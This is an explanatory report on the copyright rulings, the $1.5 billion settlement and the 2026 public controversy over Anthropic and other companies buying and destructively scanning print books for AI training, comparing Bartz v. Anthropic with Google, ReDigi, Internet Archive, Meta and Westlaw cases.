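| Amount copied | Whole books, which search required; the public sees snippets | Whole books, which replacement required; the public sees nothing |
| Effect on the market | Some lost sales, but no serious substitute for the books | Neutral: any lost sales of digital copies didn't count |
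| Number of copies | Went up | Stayed the same |
| Security | Google documented strong protection | No evidence that Anthropic couldn't protect the files |
| Public benefit | Anyone can search the books | No part of the reason for allowing the scanning |

Leval and Alsup handled security differently. In *Authors Guild v Google*, Leval first looked for evidence that Google protected its scans, and the plaintiffs had to respond only after Google provided it. Alsup relied mostly on a lack of evidence against Anthropic, writing that there was "no inkling" in the record of a plan to redistribute the scans or an inability to keep outsiders away from them. Yet when he discussed the pirated files, he criticized Anthropic's library for lacking internal controls on access and use. Anthropic had the burden of proving fair use, so he could reasonably have asked it for more evidence.

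The public benefit is also much easier to see in Google's case. Leval wrote that copyright is mainly intended to benefit the public, and he could point to a free search engine. Alsup praised AI when he discussed training, but he approved the scanning because it took nothing from authors that the law protects. He would presumably have ruled the same way if only Anthropic had benefited from the scanning.

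### Two rulings that point the other way

In *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, the Authors Guild welcomed the ruling on piracy but called the rest a misreading of the law and predicted that an appeals court would reverse it. The Guild said Alsup had overlooked two decisions of the Second Circuit in New York. Alsup did not discuss either decision. He wasn't bound by them, because California is in a different circuit, but both dealt with similar questions.

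The first was about ReDigi, a company that ran an online marketplace for second-hand music files. Normally, someone who sends a file keeps the original. ReDigi's software broke a song into blocks of about 4,000 bytes and deleted each block from the seller's computer as it sent it. The whole song therefore never existed in two places at once, and ReDigi said it was moving the file without copying it.

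Leval (2018) disagreed in *Capitol Records, LLC v. Redigi Inc*, reasoning that ReDigi had made a new copy because the song ended up on a new device. He added that a court can't ignore the statute just because the copier tries to make up for the copying through "counterbalancing destruction" of the original.

Leval was addressing a different question from Alsup. He was deciding whether ReDigi had made a copy at all, while Alsup accepted that Anthropic had made copies and asked whether they were fair. Leval did go on to consider fair use, but he ruled against ReDigi mainly because it was selling songs to people who might otherwise have bought them from the record companies, and Anthropic wasn't selling its scans.

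Parts of the opinion help Anthropic. Leval pointed out that ReDigi did not deliver music "in more convenient and usable form" to someone already entitled to it, whereas Alsup thought Anthropic had done roughly that with its books. In a footnote, Leval wrote that copying a user's music solely to store it online "would likely be fair use". According to *ReDigi and the Path Forward for Digital Exhaustion*, which criticizes the decision, Leval kept closely to the facts of that dispute and left some room for future cases.

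The Guild's other precedent, the Second Circuit's 2024 decision in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive*, is a bigger problem for Alsup's reasoning. The Internet Archive scanned printed books and lent the scans online for free. It normally lent no more scans of a title at once than it and its partner libraries had paper copies. It kept its own paper copies in shipping containers. Many of these books came from Better World Books, a used-book company that reportedly also sold books to Anthropic.

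Four publishers sued the Internet Archive over 127 books and won. The Archive argued that its one-to-one lending only replaced the loan of a paper book. The New York judges held that digitising a printed book is "not transformative", and that changing a work's medium is a way of making a derivative work. Alsup said almost the opposite less than a year later. Both rulings cited the 1994 appeal decision in *Texaco*. Alsup cited its suggestion that reducing the bulk of articles might count in favour of the person copying them, while the New York judges cited its statement that such copying "merely transforms the material object" that contains the work.

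The outcomes of the two cases are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. The Internet Archive had 5.9 million users, who borrowed about 70,000 books a day and could read them in full. It also advertised its scans to libraries as an alternative to buying e-books. Anthropic's scans had no readers outside the company, so they couldn't take readers away from publishers in the same way.

If a New York court had heard Anthropic's case, it would probably have held that the format change was not transformative. Anthropic would then have needed to win by showing that the scanning did not harm the market, or persuade the court to treat scanning as part of training, as it had asked Alsup to do.

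Anthropic's win on scanning makes an uncomfortable contrast with the Internet Archive's loss. The Archive is a non-profit that kept the paper books and let people read the scans, while Anthropic is a business that threw the paper away and kept the scans to itself.

### The e-book remark in the Google ruling

Leval had described the e-book version of a novel as a typical derivative work, and a PDF of a scanned novel looks rather like an e-book.

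Alsup answered that a derivative work has to add or remove creative material, as a translation or an abridgement does, and that Anthropic had changed only the format. In a footnote, he added that the authors had conceded the point. They had told the court in writing that they were suing over the copying of their books and "not alleging infringement" of their right to make derivative works.

The concession is the stronger answer. The statute's list of derivative works includes translations and films, but ends with "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". Leval quoted those words in the Google case, but Alsup left them out and relied on a later sentence about revisions that amount to an original work of authorship. His reading may be correct, but he didn't explain why the broader phrase excludes a scan. Authors who had not made the same concession could ask another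 court to consider whether it does.

Leval's warning about a "strong" claim also applied only to digital books made available to the public, and Anthropic kept its versions private.

### Lost sales of digital copies

The Authors Guild also objected that Alsup had insisted on ruling before the two sides had finished gathering evidence, especially about harm to authors. But Anthropic had requested the early ruling, and Alsup allowed it. Where evidence was missing, he counted that against Anthropic.

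For the purchased books, the judge assumed that Anthropic would otherwise have bought digital copies from the authors, and that they could have charged more for these than for print copies. He held that these losses didn't matter, because authors have no right to charge different prices for the same book in different markets. More evidence of lost digital sales would therefore probably not have changed his mind.

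He took that principle from *Kirtsaeng*, the Supreme Court's 2013 decision on first sale. But that case was about reselling textbooks the publisher had already printed, and nobody had made a new copy. The Guild pointed out that authors license print, electronic and audio rights separately, as the Copyright Act allows. If a publisher may sell an e-book licence separately, then scanning a used paperback to avoid buying that licence arguably takes something the law protects. The New York judges in the Internet Archive case considered harm to the market for a book in every format.

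The losses to authors could add up. Suppose ten companies each want a digital copy of a novel that costs $15 as an e-book. If they all buy it, they spend $150 and the author gets a share, but if they all scan used paperbacks instead, the author gets nothing. Alsup accepted that kind of loss in Anthropic's case but didn't discuss what would happen if the practice became common.

### What if Anthropic had kept the paper?

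In each case in the table, Anthropic buys one printed book, scans it and keeps the scan permanently. Anthropic destroyed the paper, and Alsup ruled only on that case. The other three answers are inferences from his reasoning, and another judge might disagree with them.

| What Anthropic does with the paper | Copies afterwards | Likely answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys it | One scan | Fair use | Alsup's ruling |
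| Stores it | A scan and a book, both at Anthropic | Probably fair use if nobody uses the book | Inference |
| Resells it | A scan at Anthropic and a book elsewhere | Probably not fair use | Inference |
| Donates it | A scan at Anthropic and a book elsewhere | Probably not fair use, but less certain | Inference |

If Anthropic kept the paper books after scanning them, it could no longer argue that one copy had replaced another or that scanning saved space, but it could still argue that the scans made the text searchable and stayed within the company. The extra copy would not necessarily make the scanning unlawful, since the number of copies also rose in *Sony* and the Google case. Paper books sealed in a warehouse would look much like backups. But if one employee read the paper book while another read the scan, Anthropic would have two working copies while paying for only one. That would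 be closer to the desk copies in *Texaco*, which the court held unlawful.

Reselling a book after scanning it is harder to defend. The first-sale rule would let Anthropic sell the paper book, but it wouldn't let Anthropic keep a copy. Alsup treated the scan as a replacement for a book that Anthropic owned, and after the sale it would no longer own one. Ten companies could scan the same paperback in turn, each buying it from the last, and the author would earn only one royalty. Anthropic would also have needed a scanning method that kept the books bound, since few people would buy loose pages.

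On Alsup's reasoning, donating the book to a school would be legally riskier than pulping it, because donation would leave as many copies as resale and the school might otherwise have bought one. But donation would do more good than pulping, and Anthropic would make no money from the paper. A judge might give that some weight.

Google had also kept its scans while other people kept the books, but it won because of what it did with the scans, not because they replaced the books. Anthropic could try a similar argument if it scanned a book, used the text only for training, deleted the scan and then gave the book away. Alsup had held that training was fair use, and he contrasted Anthropic with an image search engine that deleted its full-size copies as soon as it had made thumbnails. But deleting its scans would have meant giving up the permanent library Anthropic wanted of every book it scanned.

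## After June 2025: the settlement and the reach of the two rulings

Alsup's ruling left the claims over the pirated copies for a jury. In July 2025 he allowed the three authors to represent other copyright owners whose books were in LibGen or PiLiMi, two of the three pirated collections that Anthropic had downloaded. This greatly increased Anthropic's potential losses, because US law sets damages for each work, usually at least $750 and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For the 482,460 books the settlement later covered, the total would be between about $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in August, before any trial.

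### Which books qualify

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) covers a book only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It was in the LibGen or PiLiMi files that Anthropic downloaded.
- It has an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent.
- Its owner registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.
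- It is on a list that the two sides drew up, known as the Works List.

These conditions are a large part of why the settlement covers fewer than half a million books out of more than seven million pirated copies. Many of the copies were also duplicates. The registration rule excluded many authors, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), and some of them blame their publishers for never filing the paperwork.

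The payment is about $3,000 a book before costs. The novelist Courtney Milan, whose calculation Writer Beware reproduces, subtracted about $122 million for lawyers and administration, divided the rest by the 440,490 books claimed by April 2026, and got $3,127 a book. This is more than $3,000 even after costs because the money for unclaimed books goes to the other claimants. A publisher that still holds the rights to a book normally gets half the payment.

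Alsup compared the sum with Google's failed settlement, which offered at most $300 for a book Google had already scanned. That deal would also have let Google sell books, whereas Anthropic's settlement gives it no future rights.

### Payment for the downloads, not the scans

The table shows how the settlement treats three kinds of book, assuming that the pirated ones meet the other conditions.

| What Anthropic did | Payment | What Anthropic must delete | Claims over past copying |
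|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated the book | About $3,000 | The pirated files | Given up |
| Pirated it, then bought and scanned it | About $3,000 | The pirated files, but not the scan | Given up |
| Only bought and scanned it | Nothing | Nothing | Not affected |

So the settlement pays no more for a novel like *The Herd*, which Anthropic both pirated and bought, than for one it only pirated, and it pays nothing for books that Anthropic only bought and scanned.

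Under the settlement's deletion clause, Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and every copy made from them, but it "will not delete any scanned copies of the works". One author asked the court to ban training on scanned books as well. The judge refused because such a ban went beyond the settlement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

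Owners who stayed in the settlement gave up their claims over past scanning and training as well as past downloading, so a little of the money arguably pays for the scanning of their books. The scanning claims were probably not worth much, though, because Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on scanning. Nobody's payment depends on whether Anthropic scanned their book.

The owners gave up only claims about what Anthropic did up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over later copying or over any Claude output that infringes their copyright. The agreement states that it is not a licence to scan books or train on them.

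Anthropic declared in the agreement that it had not used any part of LibGen or PiLiMi to train a model it released commercially. The declaration doesn't cover Books3, the third pirated collection.

### Where the settlement stands

Alsup has since retired. His successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Copyright owners responded very differently than they had to Google's settlement. People had claimed 91.3% of the listed books by April, and only 350 owners had validly opted out by the deadline, removing 1,802 books from the settlement.

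Anthropic is paying in instalments. It paid the first $300 million in October 2025, and the last payment is due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals. On the agreed schedule, $1.05 billion was due by the end of September 2026. Anthropic has to pay into the fund whether or not anyone appeals.

Authors may have to wait longer for their share. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that lawyers whom the judge had left out of the fee award appealed in August. Under the agreement, appeals that are only about fees can't hold up the payments. But on 31 August a class member also appealed, objecting to the registration rule and the size of the payments, among other things, and an appeal like that can delay everyone's money. The court told her to refile it in the proper form. No outcome seems to have been reported since, so as of December 2026 it's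 unclear when authors will be paid.

It's also unclear whether Anthropic has deleted the pirated files. It had 30 days from the final judgment to do so, which would have been 19 August, but the agreement exempts anything it has a legal duty to preserve. Anthropic still faces other lawsuits, including a group brought by 100 authors and publishers who opted out, so it may have to keep some of the files as evidence.

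### Why no higher court reviewed the scanning ruling

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic had asked for permission to appeal the fair use order early, and in August Alsup refused to pause the case in the meantime, according to IPWatchdog's *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History* (2025). Anthropic had won on training and scanning, so it presumably wanted to overturn the part about piracy. It had also asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, to review Alsup's decision to let the authors sue as a group.

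Only the authors had a reason to appeal the scanning ruling. They could have appealed after a trial, but they settled instead, and Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case permanently. The settlement therefore ended the most direct route to a higher court. The appeals filed since then are about the settlement and the fees, so the Authors Guild's prediction that an appeals court would reverse Alsup is still untested.

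Another author could raise the question in a new lawsuit. Copyright owners whose books Anthropic bought but never pirated are outside the settlement and keep whatever claims they have.

### Which courts must follow each ruling

An appeals court's ruling binds all the federal trial judges in its circuit. A trial judge's ruling settles the dispute between the two sides, but other judges don't have to follow it, even those on the same court. Judges who aren't bound by a ruling may still follow it if they find the reasoning convincing.

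| Case | Court and date | Result on fair use | Courts that must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Authors Guild v. Google* | Second Circuit, October 2015 | Fair use | Federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Trial judge in Northern California, 23 June 2025 | Fair use for training and for scanning purchased books, but not for the pirated library | None |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Another trial judge in Northern California, 25 June 2025 | Fair use, because the authors lacked evidence of harm | None |
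| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Third Circuit, 29 September 2026 | Not fair use | Federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands |

The difference matters in the lawsuits against OpenAI before a federal judge in New York, who has to follow Leval's ruling on Google but not Alsup's on Anthropic. If OpenAI defended scanning purchased books as a mere format change, it would also have to address the Second Circuit's 2024 decision against the Internet Archive.

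### *Kadrey v. Meta*: harm from competing books

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district ruled for Meta, the owner of Facebook, in a similar case. Thirteen writers had sued the company for downloading their books from shadow libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but unlike Alsup, he thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

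He based his decision on the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market. The writers' first argument was that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but the evidence showed it producing only tiny fragments. Their second was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training, and Chhabria replied that copyright owners aren't entitled to the market for such licences.

He thought a third argument, now usually called market dilution, was much stronger. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of romance novels, and people then use it to produce new romances cheaply and in huge numbers. Even if none of the new books copies an old one, together they would take readers away from human authors. Chhabria expected this to hurt little-known writers more than famous ones. The thirteen writers lost because they had barely raised the argument and had no real evidence for it. He stressed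 that his ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general, and because the case wasn't a class action, the ruling bound only those thirteen writers.

Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write, because of the difference in scale. But it isn't clear whether copyright law should count harm from new books that copy nothing, since that is normally just competition.

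The market dilution argument threatens Google's book search much less, because the search doesn't generate books. It also doesn't directly undermine Alsup's scanning ruling, because he approved the scans as replacements for paper books, not as a step in training. If an appeals court adopted Chhabria's view, Anthropic could in theory keep its scanned library but lose the right to train on it.

The two judges also disagreed about pirated books. Alsup treated building a library as a separate use from training. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads in light of their purpose, which was training. Alsup had rejected a similar argument from Anthropic.

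### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: training a direct competitor

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which briefly summarize the points of law in each court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search tool that took a lawyer's question and returned passages from court opinions. Ross trained it on questions and answers that a contractor had based largely on the headnotes.

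Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge, at first wanted a jury to decide whether this was fair use, but he changed his mind and ruled against Ross in February 2025. Bibas (2025) introduced the reversal in *Memorandum Opinion* by writing that wisdom "does not always find me". He concluded that the use wasn't transformative, because Ross was building a rival to Westlaw, and that it harmed a possible market for AI training data.

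Bibas wasn't bound by the Google ruling, but he agreed with Leval that the third fair use factor depends on how much of the work the public gets to see. Ross never showed the headnotes to its users, so that factor favoured the company. Ross still lost, so not showing copies to the public isn't always enough to establish fair use.

The Third Circuit upheld the result on 29 September 2026, in an opinion by Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The panel treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

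Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, thinks companies like Anthropic should be worried (Madigan, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance calls the decision a disservice to fair use (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). It also thinks the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea. This is a natural objection to protecting headnotes, since many of them stay close to the judge's own words.

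The Third Circuit judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, the kind that writes new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. The court's emphasis on competition leaves intact the distinction Alsup drew between Ross and Anthropic.

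Alsup's ruling still appears to be the only US decision on buying print books and destructively scanning them for AI. Ross didn't buy and scan books, and neither did Meta in the part of its case that Chhabria decided.

### Whether Google can train AI on its library scans

Google has trained language models on books, but hasn't said where it got them. Its 2022 paper on PaLM lists English-language books as 13% of the training data, and its 2023 technical report on Gemini, a later family of models, also lists books. The books could have come from the Library Project, but no public evidence seems to establish that they did.

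Writers and illustrators have been suing Google in Northern California since 2023 over the material it used to train its AI models. The lawsuits challenge the training in general, and no court appears to have decided whether Google trained on its library scans or whether it would be allowed to.

The 2015 ruling doesn't settle the second question, because Leval considered only search, snippets and the libraries' own copies. Under the Warhol decision, judges look at each use separately, so even if Google can lawfully use a scan in a search index, using it to train a model that writes books could be unlawful.

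Alsup's reasoning about format change would not help Google either, because it never bought the library books.

Google would still have good arguments. It made the scans lawfully, so it wouldn't face the piracy claims that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Alsup and Chhabria both found training highly transformative, and Leval approved of a tool that counts words across millions of books. The authors could answer that, unlike a word count, a model that writes novels might compete with theirs. They would also need evidence of harm, which the writers in *Kadrey* didn't have. A judge in California could decide either way, because neither Leval's ruling nor Alsup's is binding there.

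### Outside the United States

Fair use is an American rule, and Google has already lost a case under French law. In December 2009 a Paris court ordered it to pay €300,000 to the publishing group La Martinière for scanning French books without permission and showing extracts online.

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. Lawyers still dispute how far this covers training a model like Claude. A company may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires, so Anthropic's plan to "store everything forever" would be hard to defend under that rule, even for books it had bought.

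## 2026: the unsealed files and the public reaction

Alsup's June 2025 ruling in the US District Court for the Northern District of California had already made public that Anthropic was cutting up books. On its opening pages, he wrote that the company "tore off the bindings, scanned every page" and stored the files.

That same week the technology site Ars Technica ran *Anthropic destroyed millions of print books to build its AI models*. The headline was accurate, but the article said Anthropic had discarded the originals "solely for the purpose of training AI". Alsup had found that the company also wanted a permanent library, and kept scans it had decided never to train on. The article was more careful about rare books, noting that Anthropic had bought in bulk from major retailers and that nothing in the court documents indicated that any of those books were rare.

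Other outlets picked up the story. NDTV's *Anthropic Destroyed Millions Of Books To Train Its AI Models* also quoted Claude, which had been asked about the destruction, as saying that it "adds layers of complexity I'm still processing". A chatbot's answer depends heavily on the wording of the question, and it isn't a statement by Anthropic.

### January: the name and the memo

In January 2026 a judge unsealed more than 4,000 pages from the lawsuit. The Washington Post reported on them on 27 January in the article that Price excerpts. The cutting and discarding of the books had already been public for seven months. The new details were the name Project Panama, the identities of some of the booksellers, and the memo about keeping the work quiet.

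A later fact check, Snopes' *Are AI companies scanning and destroying millions of books, including rare titles?*, reproduces more of the memo, which names Tom Turvey as the project's owner. Every Anthropic employee could read the memo, but they were told not to discuss the project in public places or with anyone outside the company. The passages Snopes reproduces don't explain why Anthropic wanted secrecy. The company might have been worried about rivals, sellers raising their prices, or bad publicity. There is some evidence that it was worried about publicity, because according to Literary Hub, the Post found that some people inside Anthropic recognized that tearing up books to feed an AI model closely matched what critics already said about the industry.

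Snopes also found an internal memo from October 2024 that gives the number of books Anthropic had bought. The court blacked out the figure but left the "M" after it, so Anthropic had bought millions of books within about eight months of hiring Turvey.

### July: strange orders and viral posts

The January report drew criticism, but a much larger reaction began with booksellers in late July. TechSpot reports that sellers on the online marketplaces Alibris and Biblio had noticed a sharp rise in bulk orders from anonymous buyers. One dealer in foreign-language books saw sales change dramatically in April and had "mixed feelings", since the orders brought in money and cleared old stock.

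On 21 July the news site 404 Media offered an explanation in *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*, which described a service advertised by ISBNdb, a company that runs a large database of books. On its website, ISBNdb offered to find printed books for AI developers, in orders of 1,000 to a million, and promised to keep the buyer's identity confidential. It also warned potential clients that "the optics problem is real", because a headline about an AI company destroying two million books would win no sympathy.

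Nine days later ISBNdb took the pages down. It told readers that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book, and that the offer had been "a test of market interest", as 404 Media reported. That may be true, and no evidence has emerged that ISBNdb filled any orders. By then the story had spread, and Futurism had run a headline on 25 July about AI companies buying "antique books" and destroying them.

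According to SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), an account on X posted a short summary of the affair on 26 July. Elon Musk replied the following day, and within three days dozens of outlets had rewritten the story, many copying each other. One post on X lamenting the "sum of human thought, digitized and shredded" reached 18 million views, according to Bruggeman.

SmarterArticles attributes the timing partly to coincidence, since a judge had given the $1.5 billion settlement final approval on 20 July. The 404 Media article is a more likely trigger, because Snopes traced the rumour to it and the rumour was about books and booksellers, not the settlement.

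Musk wrote that he had asked the team at SpaceXAI, his AI company, to keep rare books in a library and scan them "the hard way", leaving the spines on. Readers mostly took this as a rebuke to Anthropic, a competitor. But his statement also suggests that SpaceXAI was scanning books itself, or planned to, and would cut up the ordinary ones.

The "hard way" is roughly what Google did. SmarterArticles argues that AI companies could easily afford it, because the extra cost is tiny compared with a training budget of billions of dollars. One estimate that Google's scanning cost about $16 a book supports this. But on Alsup's reasoning, giving the books to a library afterwards would be legally riskier than destroying them.

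### Who was placing the orders

Much of the July coverage assumed that Anthropic, or AI companies in general, had placed the strange orders, though nobody had shown this at the time.

The best-documented request went to the Dutch dealer Pieter de Vries. Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’*, found that the request came from an organisation called 2077AI, listed 3,001 titles and asked for the cost of shipping them to China. Several other Dutch dealers received the same request. According to SmarterArticles, 2077AI describes itself as a non-profit foundation in Singapore that builds open datasets. 2077AI didn't reply to Fortune's questions.

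Most of the titles on the list dated from 2020 and 2021 and came from academic publishers such as Elsevier and Routledge. The story sounded as if the sender wanted to buy up antiquarian books because De Vries sells expensive old ones, but the sender had probably emailed every Dutch bookseller they could find.

Booksellers in Germany and Switzerland reported similar orders, and some of the reports named a Canadian company, Zoom Books. The company told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the purchases were part of its normal business of recycling and trading in books.

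Most of the orders that sellers described were for unremarkable books. Charlie Becker, a bookseller in Houston, sold ordinary non-fiction from the 1970s to the 1990s, including an out-of-date guide to Denver and a manual for a defunct word processor. An Australian seller sold a $9 poetry anthology that had been on the shelf for twenty years. Rhiannon Piper's *What's Actually Being Lost When AI Destroys Books*, which collects these examples, found no solid evidence connecting the orders to any particular AI company.

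### August: a tracking device leads to Amazon

The first firm connection, on 17 August, was to Amazon. A bookseller suspected that an anonymous order of 1,000 books was going to an AI company. *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026) describes how 404 Media hid a tracking device in the shipment and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees cut the bindings off books and scan the pages.

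One of the workers spoke anonymously to 404 Media for *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (Maiberg, 2026). The worker unpacked sealed new books from Japan, German and Russian books, and boxes of what looked like library discards, many from the University of London. As far as the worker knew, colleagues then scanned the barcodes to weed out duplicates. After the cutting and scanning, they threw the loose pages into large cardboard boxes, where pages from different books got mixed.

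The barcodes fit a theory some booksellers already had, that AI companies are working through the list of all ISBNs. One bookseller suspected this because the very large orders never included very rare books without an ISBN, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData. But the theory can't explain the boxes of jumbled library discards at the warehouse, since nobody orders those title by title.

404 Media tied the Las Vegas warehouse to Amazon's own AI work. Amazon and Anthropic are easy to confuse because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so the table lists what is known about each separately.

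| Company | What the evidence shows | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It bought millions of books from 2024, and contractors cut, scanned and discarded them | That it placed any of the strange orders in 2026 |
| Amazon | Its workers cut up and scan books in Las Vegas, and one anonymous order went there | How many of the other orders were Amazon's |
| SpaceXAI | Musk implied that it scans books or plans to | That it has cut up any |
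| ISBNdb | It advertised bulk buying for AI companies | That it ever bought a book; it denies this |
| 2077AI | It asked Dutch dealers for about 3,000 recent titles | What it wanted them for |
| Zoom Books | Reports linked it to bulk orders in Europe | That the books went to AI companies; it denies this |

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic's fullest public answer appears in Tom's Guide's *Millions of books are reportedly being slaughtered to train AI*. The company made these points:

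- It trains Claude on public web data, datasets it acquires commercially, and data it generates itself.
- Sourcing books is "a widely used approach" across the AI industry.
- None of its programmes "buy and destroy 'rare' or 'antiquarian' books". It buys from regular commercial markets.
- Much of the online discussion seemed to refer to the Bartz settlement. Anthropic settled after the court had found that training on books was fair use, a ruling that "still stands". It quoted Alsup's comparison of Claude to a reader who hopes to become a writer.
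- The case concerned downloads from LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic never commercially released a model trained on either, and earned no revenue from one.
- It was pleased that more than 91% of the authors and publishers covered had claimed their share.

Anthropic's statement is mostly consistent with the court record but has some gaps. The ruling still stands, but no other judge has to follow it. The point about commercial models, like the settlement agreement, leaves out Books3. The 91% is the share of listed books that someone had claimed, which isn't quite the same as the share of authors and publishers. Anthropic did not deny cutting up ordinary books, and it did not explain here why it had wanted to keep the project quiet.

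The word "rare" caused the most confusion. Snopes had found an August 2024 email exchange in which Turvey agreed with Wonder Book, a bulk bookseller, that "less common books are a great place to start". A reader then pointed out that Anthropic had told the Guardian it didn't scan rare books. Snopes (2026) wrote in its August newsletter that it had asked Anthropic to define the term. Anthropic first sent the same statement again, but eventually distinguished "rare and valuable" books, meaning collectors' items, from books that are merely harder to find, such as professional and reference works.

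Anthropic's denial therefore doesn't cover books that are hard to find but that collectors don't want. For example, a hypothetical engineering monograph that sold 400 copies in 1983 and now costs $12 used wouldn't be rare by Anthropic's definition, although a researcher might struggle to find another copy. Snopes kept its "mostly true" rating for the claim that AI companies destroy books, including rare ones.

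Another document in the files, a 211-page guide to the process, includes a suspicious-looking link to a category called "Antiques and Collectibles" on the website of a publishing trade group. Snopes couldn't tell whether this meant antique books or books about antiques. The second is more likely, because the trade group's categories describe a book's subject.

### What critics said

Many critics treated the destruction as a symbol of what AI companies are doing to writing. In *AI Companies Are Pulping Our Humanity*, published in the arts magazine Hyperallergic, Simon (2026) predicted a future in which "soulless LLMs swell while the shelves starve". Gonzales (2026), in *Burning the Past to Build the Future*, found it ironic that Anthropic was consuming old books for human writing that its own technology was making harder to find. Anthropic did value old books partly because no chatbot could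 have written them, so that criticism has some basis.

In the Irish Times column *Why are AI firms bulk buying and pulping books?*, Carolan (2026) answered that it's cheaper than paying writers. Cost was one of Anthropic's reasons, but many copyright owners would also have been hard to find, whatever Anthropic was willing to pay.

Hana Lee Goldin, a librarian, argued in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This* (2026) that anonymous buying hides the destruction from the sellers, and that no record shows which titles were destroyed. The claim about records is slightly overstated for Anthropic, which catalogued the books it scanned, though the catalogue isn't public.

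Cottrill Research's *This Is Troubling* reports that the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, called the destruction "a free speech, social justice, and cultural heritage issue" as well as a copyright one.

On 21 August a group of advocacy organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, to investigate AI companies for destroying books. Common Dreams' *'Hoard and Destroy'?* (2026) names Demand Progress among them. According to Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026), they argued that a company that scans a book and then destroys it also keeps it from competitors, which raises the cost of starting a rival. They did not ask the FTC to restrict AI training.

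That could happen with a book that survives in only a handful of copies. The argument is much less convincing for a paperback with thousands of copies on sale, since a start-up can buy another copy. A large company's greater advantage is probably having the money to buy and scan millions of books. As of early December 2026, the FTC doesn't appear to have announced an investigation.

### Booksellers and defenders

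Booksellers were calmer than the people writing about them. Ken Gloss, who owns the Brattle Book Shop in Boston, had received several anonymous orders for obscure titles, but none for books with antique value. In Kiowa County Press' *Destructive AI book scanning practices raise concern for rare books*, Gloss accepted that the cutting reminds people of book burning, but pointed out that people recycle books every day. Gloss also did not want to question customers about their plans. Susan Benne, who runs the Antiquarian Booksellers' Association of America, understood why people were upset, but neither Benne nor the other members Benne had spoken to knew of any rare book bought just to train AI.

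Francesca Mancino wrote the most prominent defence, in the New Yorker. According to Bruggeman's summary of the essay, she found little substance in the criticism. Mancino also interviewed Melanie Walsh, an information scientist at the University of Washington, who suggested that some obscure academic books might have more influence through Claude than they would have had on a shelf. That is plausible for a monograph nobody has opened in years, though readers of Claude's answers usually won't know which books contributed to them.

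Bruggeman argues in an essay published on 29 September that people have always thrown away huge numbers of books. Libraries regularly "weed" their shelves to make room. Bruggeman used to buy books at library and estate sales in Ohio and resell them on Amazon, and found that 60 to 70% of a typical haul wasn't worth listing. Many of the leftovers at such sales went to a landfill or a recycler, and nothing is lost by first scanning a book that is headed there anyway.

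This is a good answer to anyone who finds cutting up a used book shocking in itself, but it works less well for scarce titles. A librarian who weeds a collection decides which books to keep, as Bruggeman says, whereas a buyer who wants one copy of everything will take the scarce ones too. Bruggeman also treats Alsup's ruling as settling the matter, but supports this with a passage about training, not scanning. A judge can also decide that destroying a book is lawful without deciding that it's a good idea.

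A writer for the Norman Mailer Society (2026) sympathized for a more personal reason, having cut up books on a university department's paper cutter in 2010 to scan them. The writer reasoned at the time, much as Alsup later did, that this was moving a book into a new form and not making an extra copy.

### Mistakes in the coverage

Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated downloads. In July, summaries like the OECD monitor's again spread the most common mistake, that it paid for cutting up books. Tom's Hardware avoided that mistake but called the settlement a "fine". Tom's Guide dated the agreement to July 2026, when a judge gave it final approval, but the two sides had made it almost a year earlier.

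Some outlets presented old information as new. On 5 August, Saueurs called the documents "recently unsealed", though they had been public since January and described purchases from 2024.

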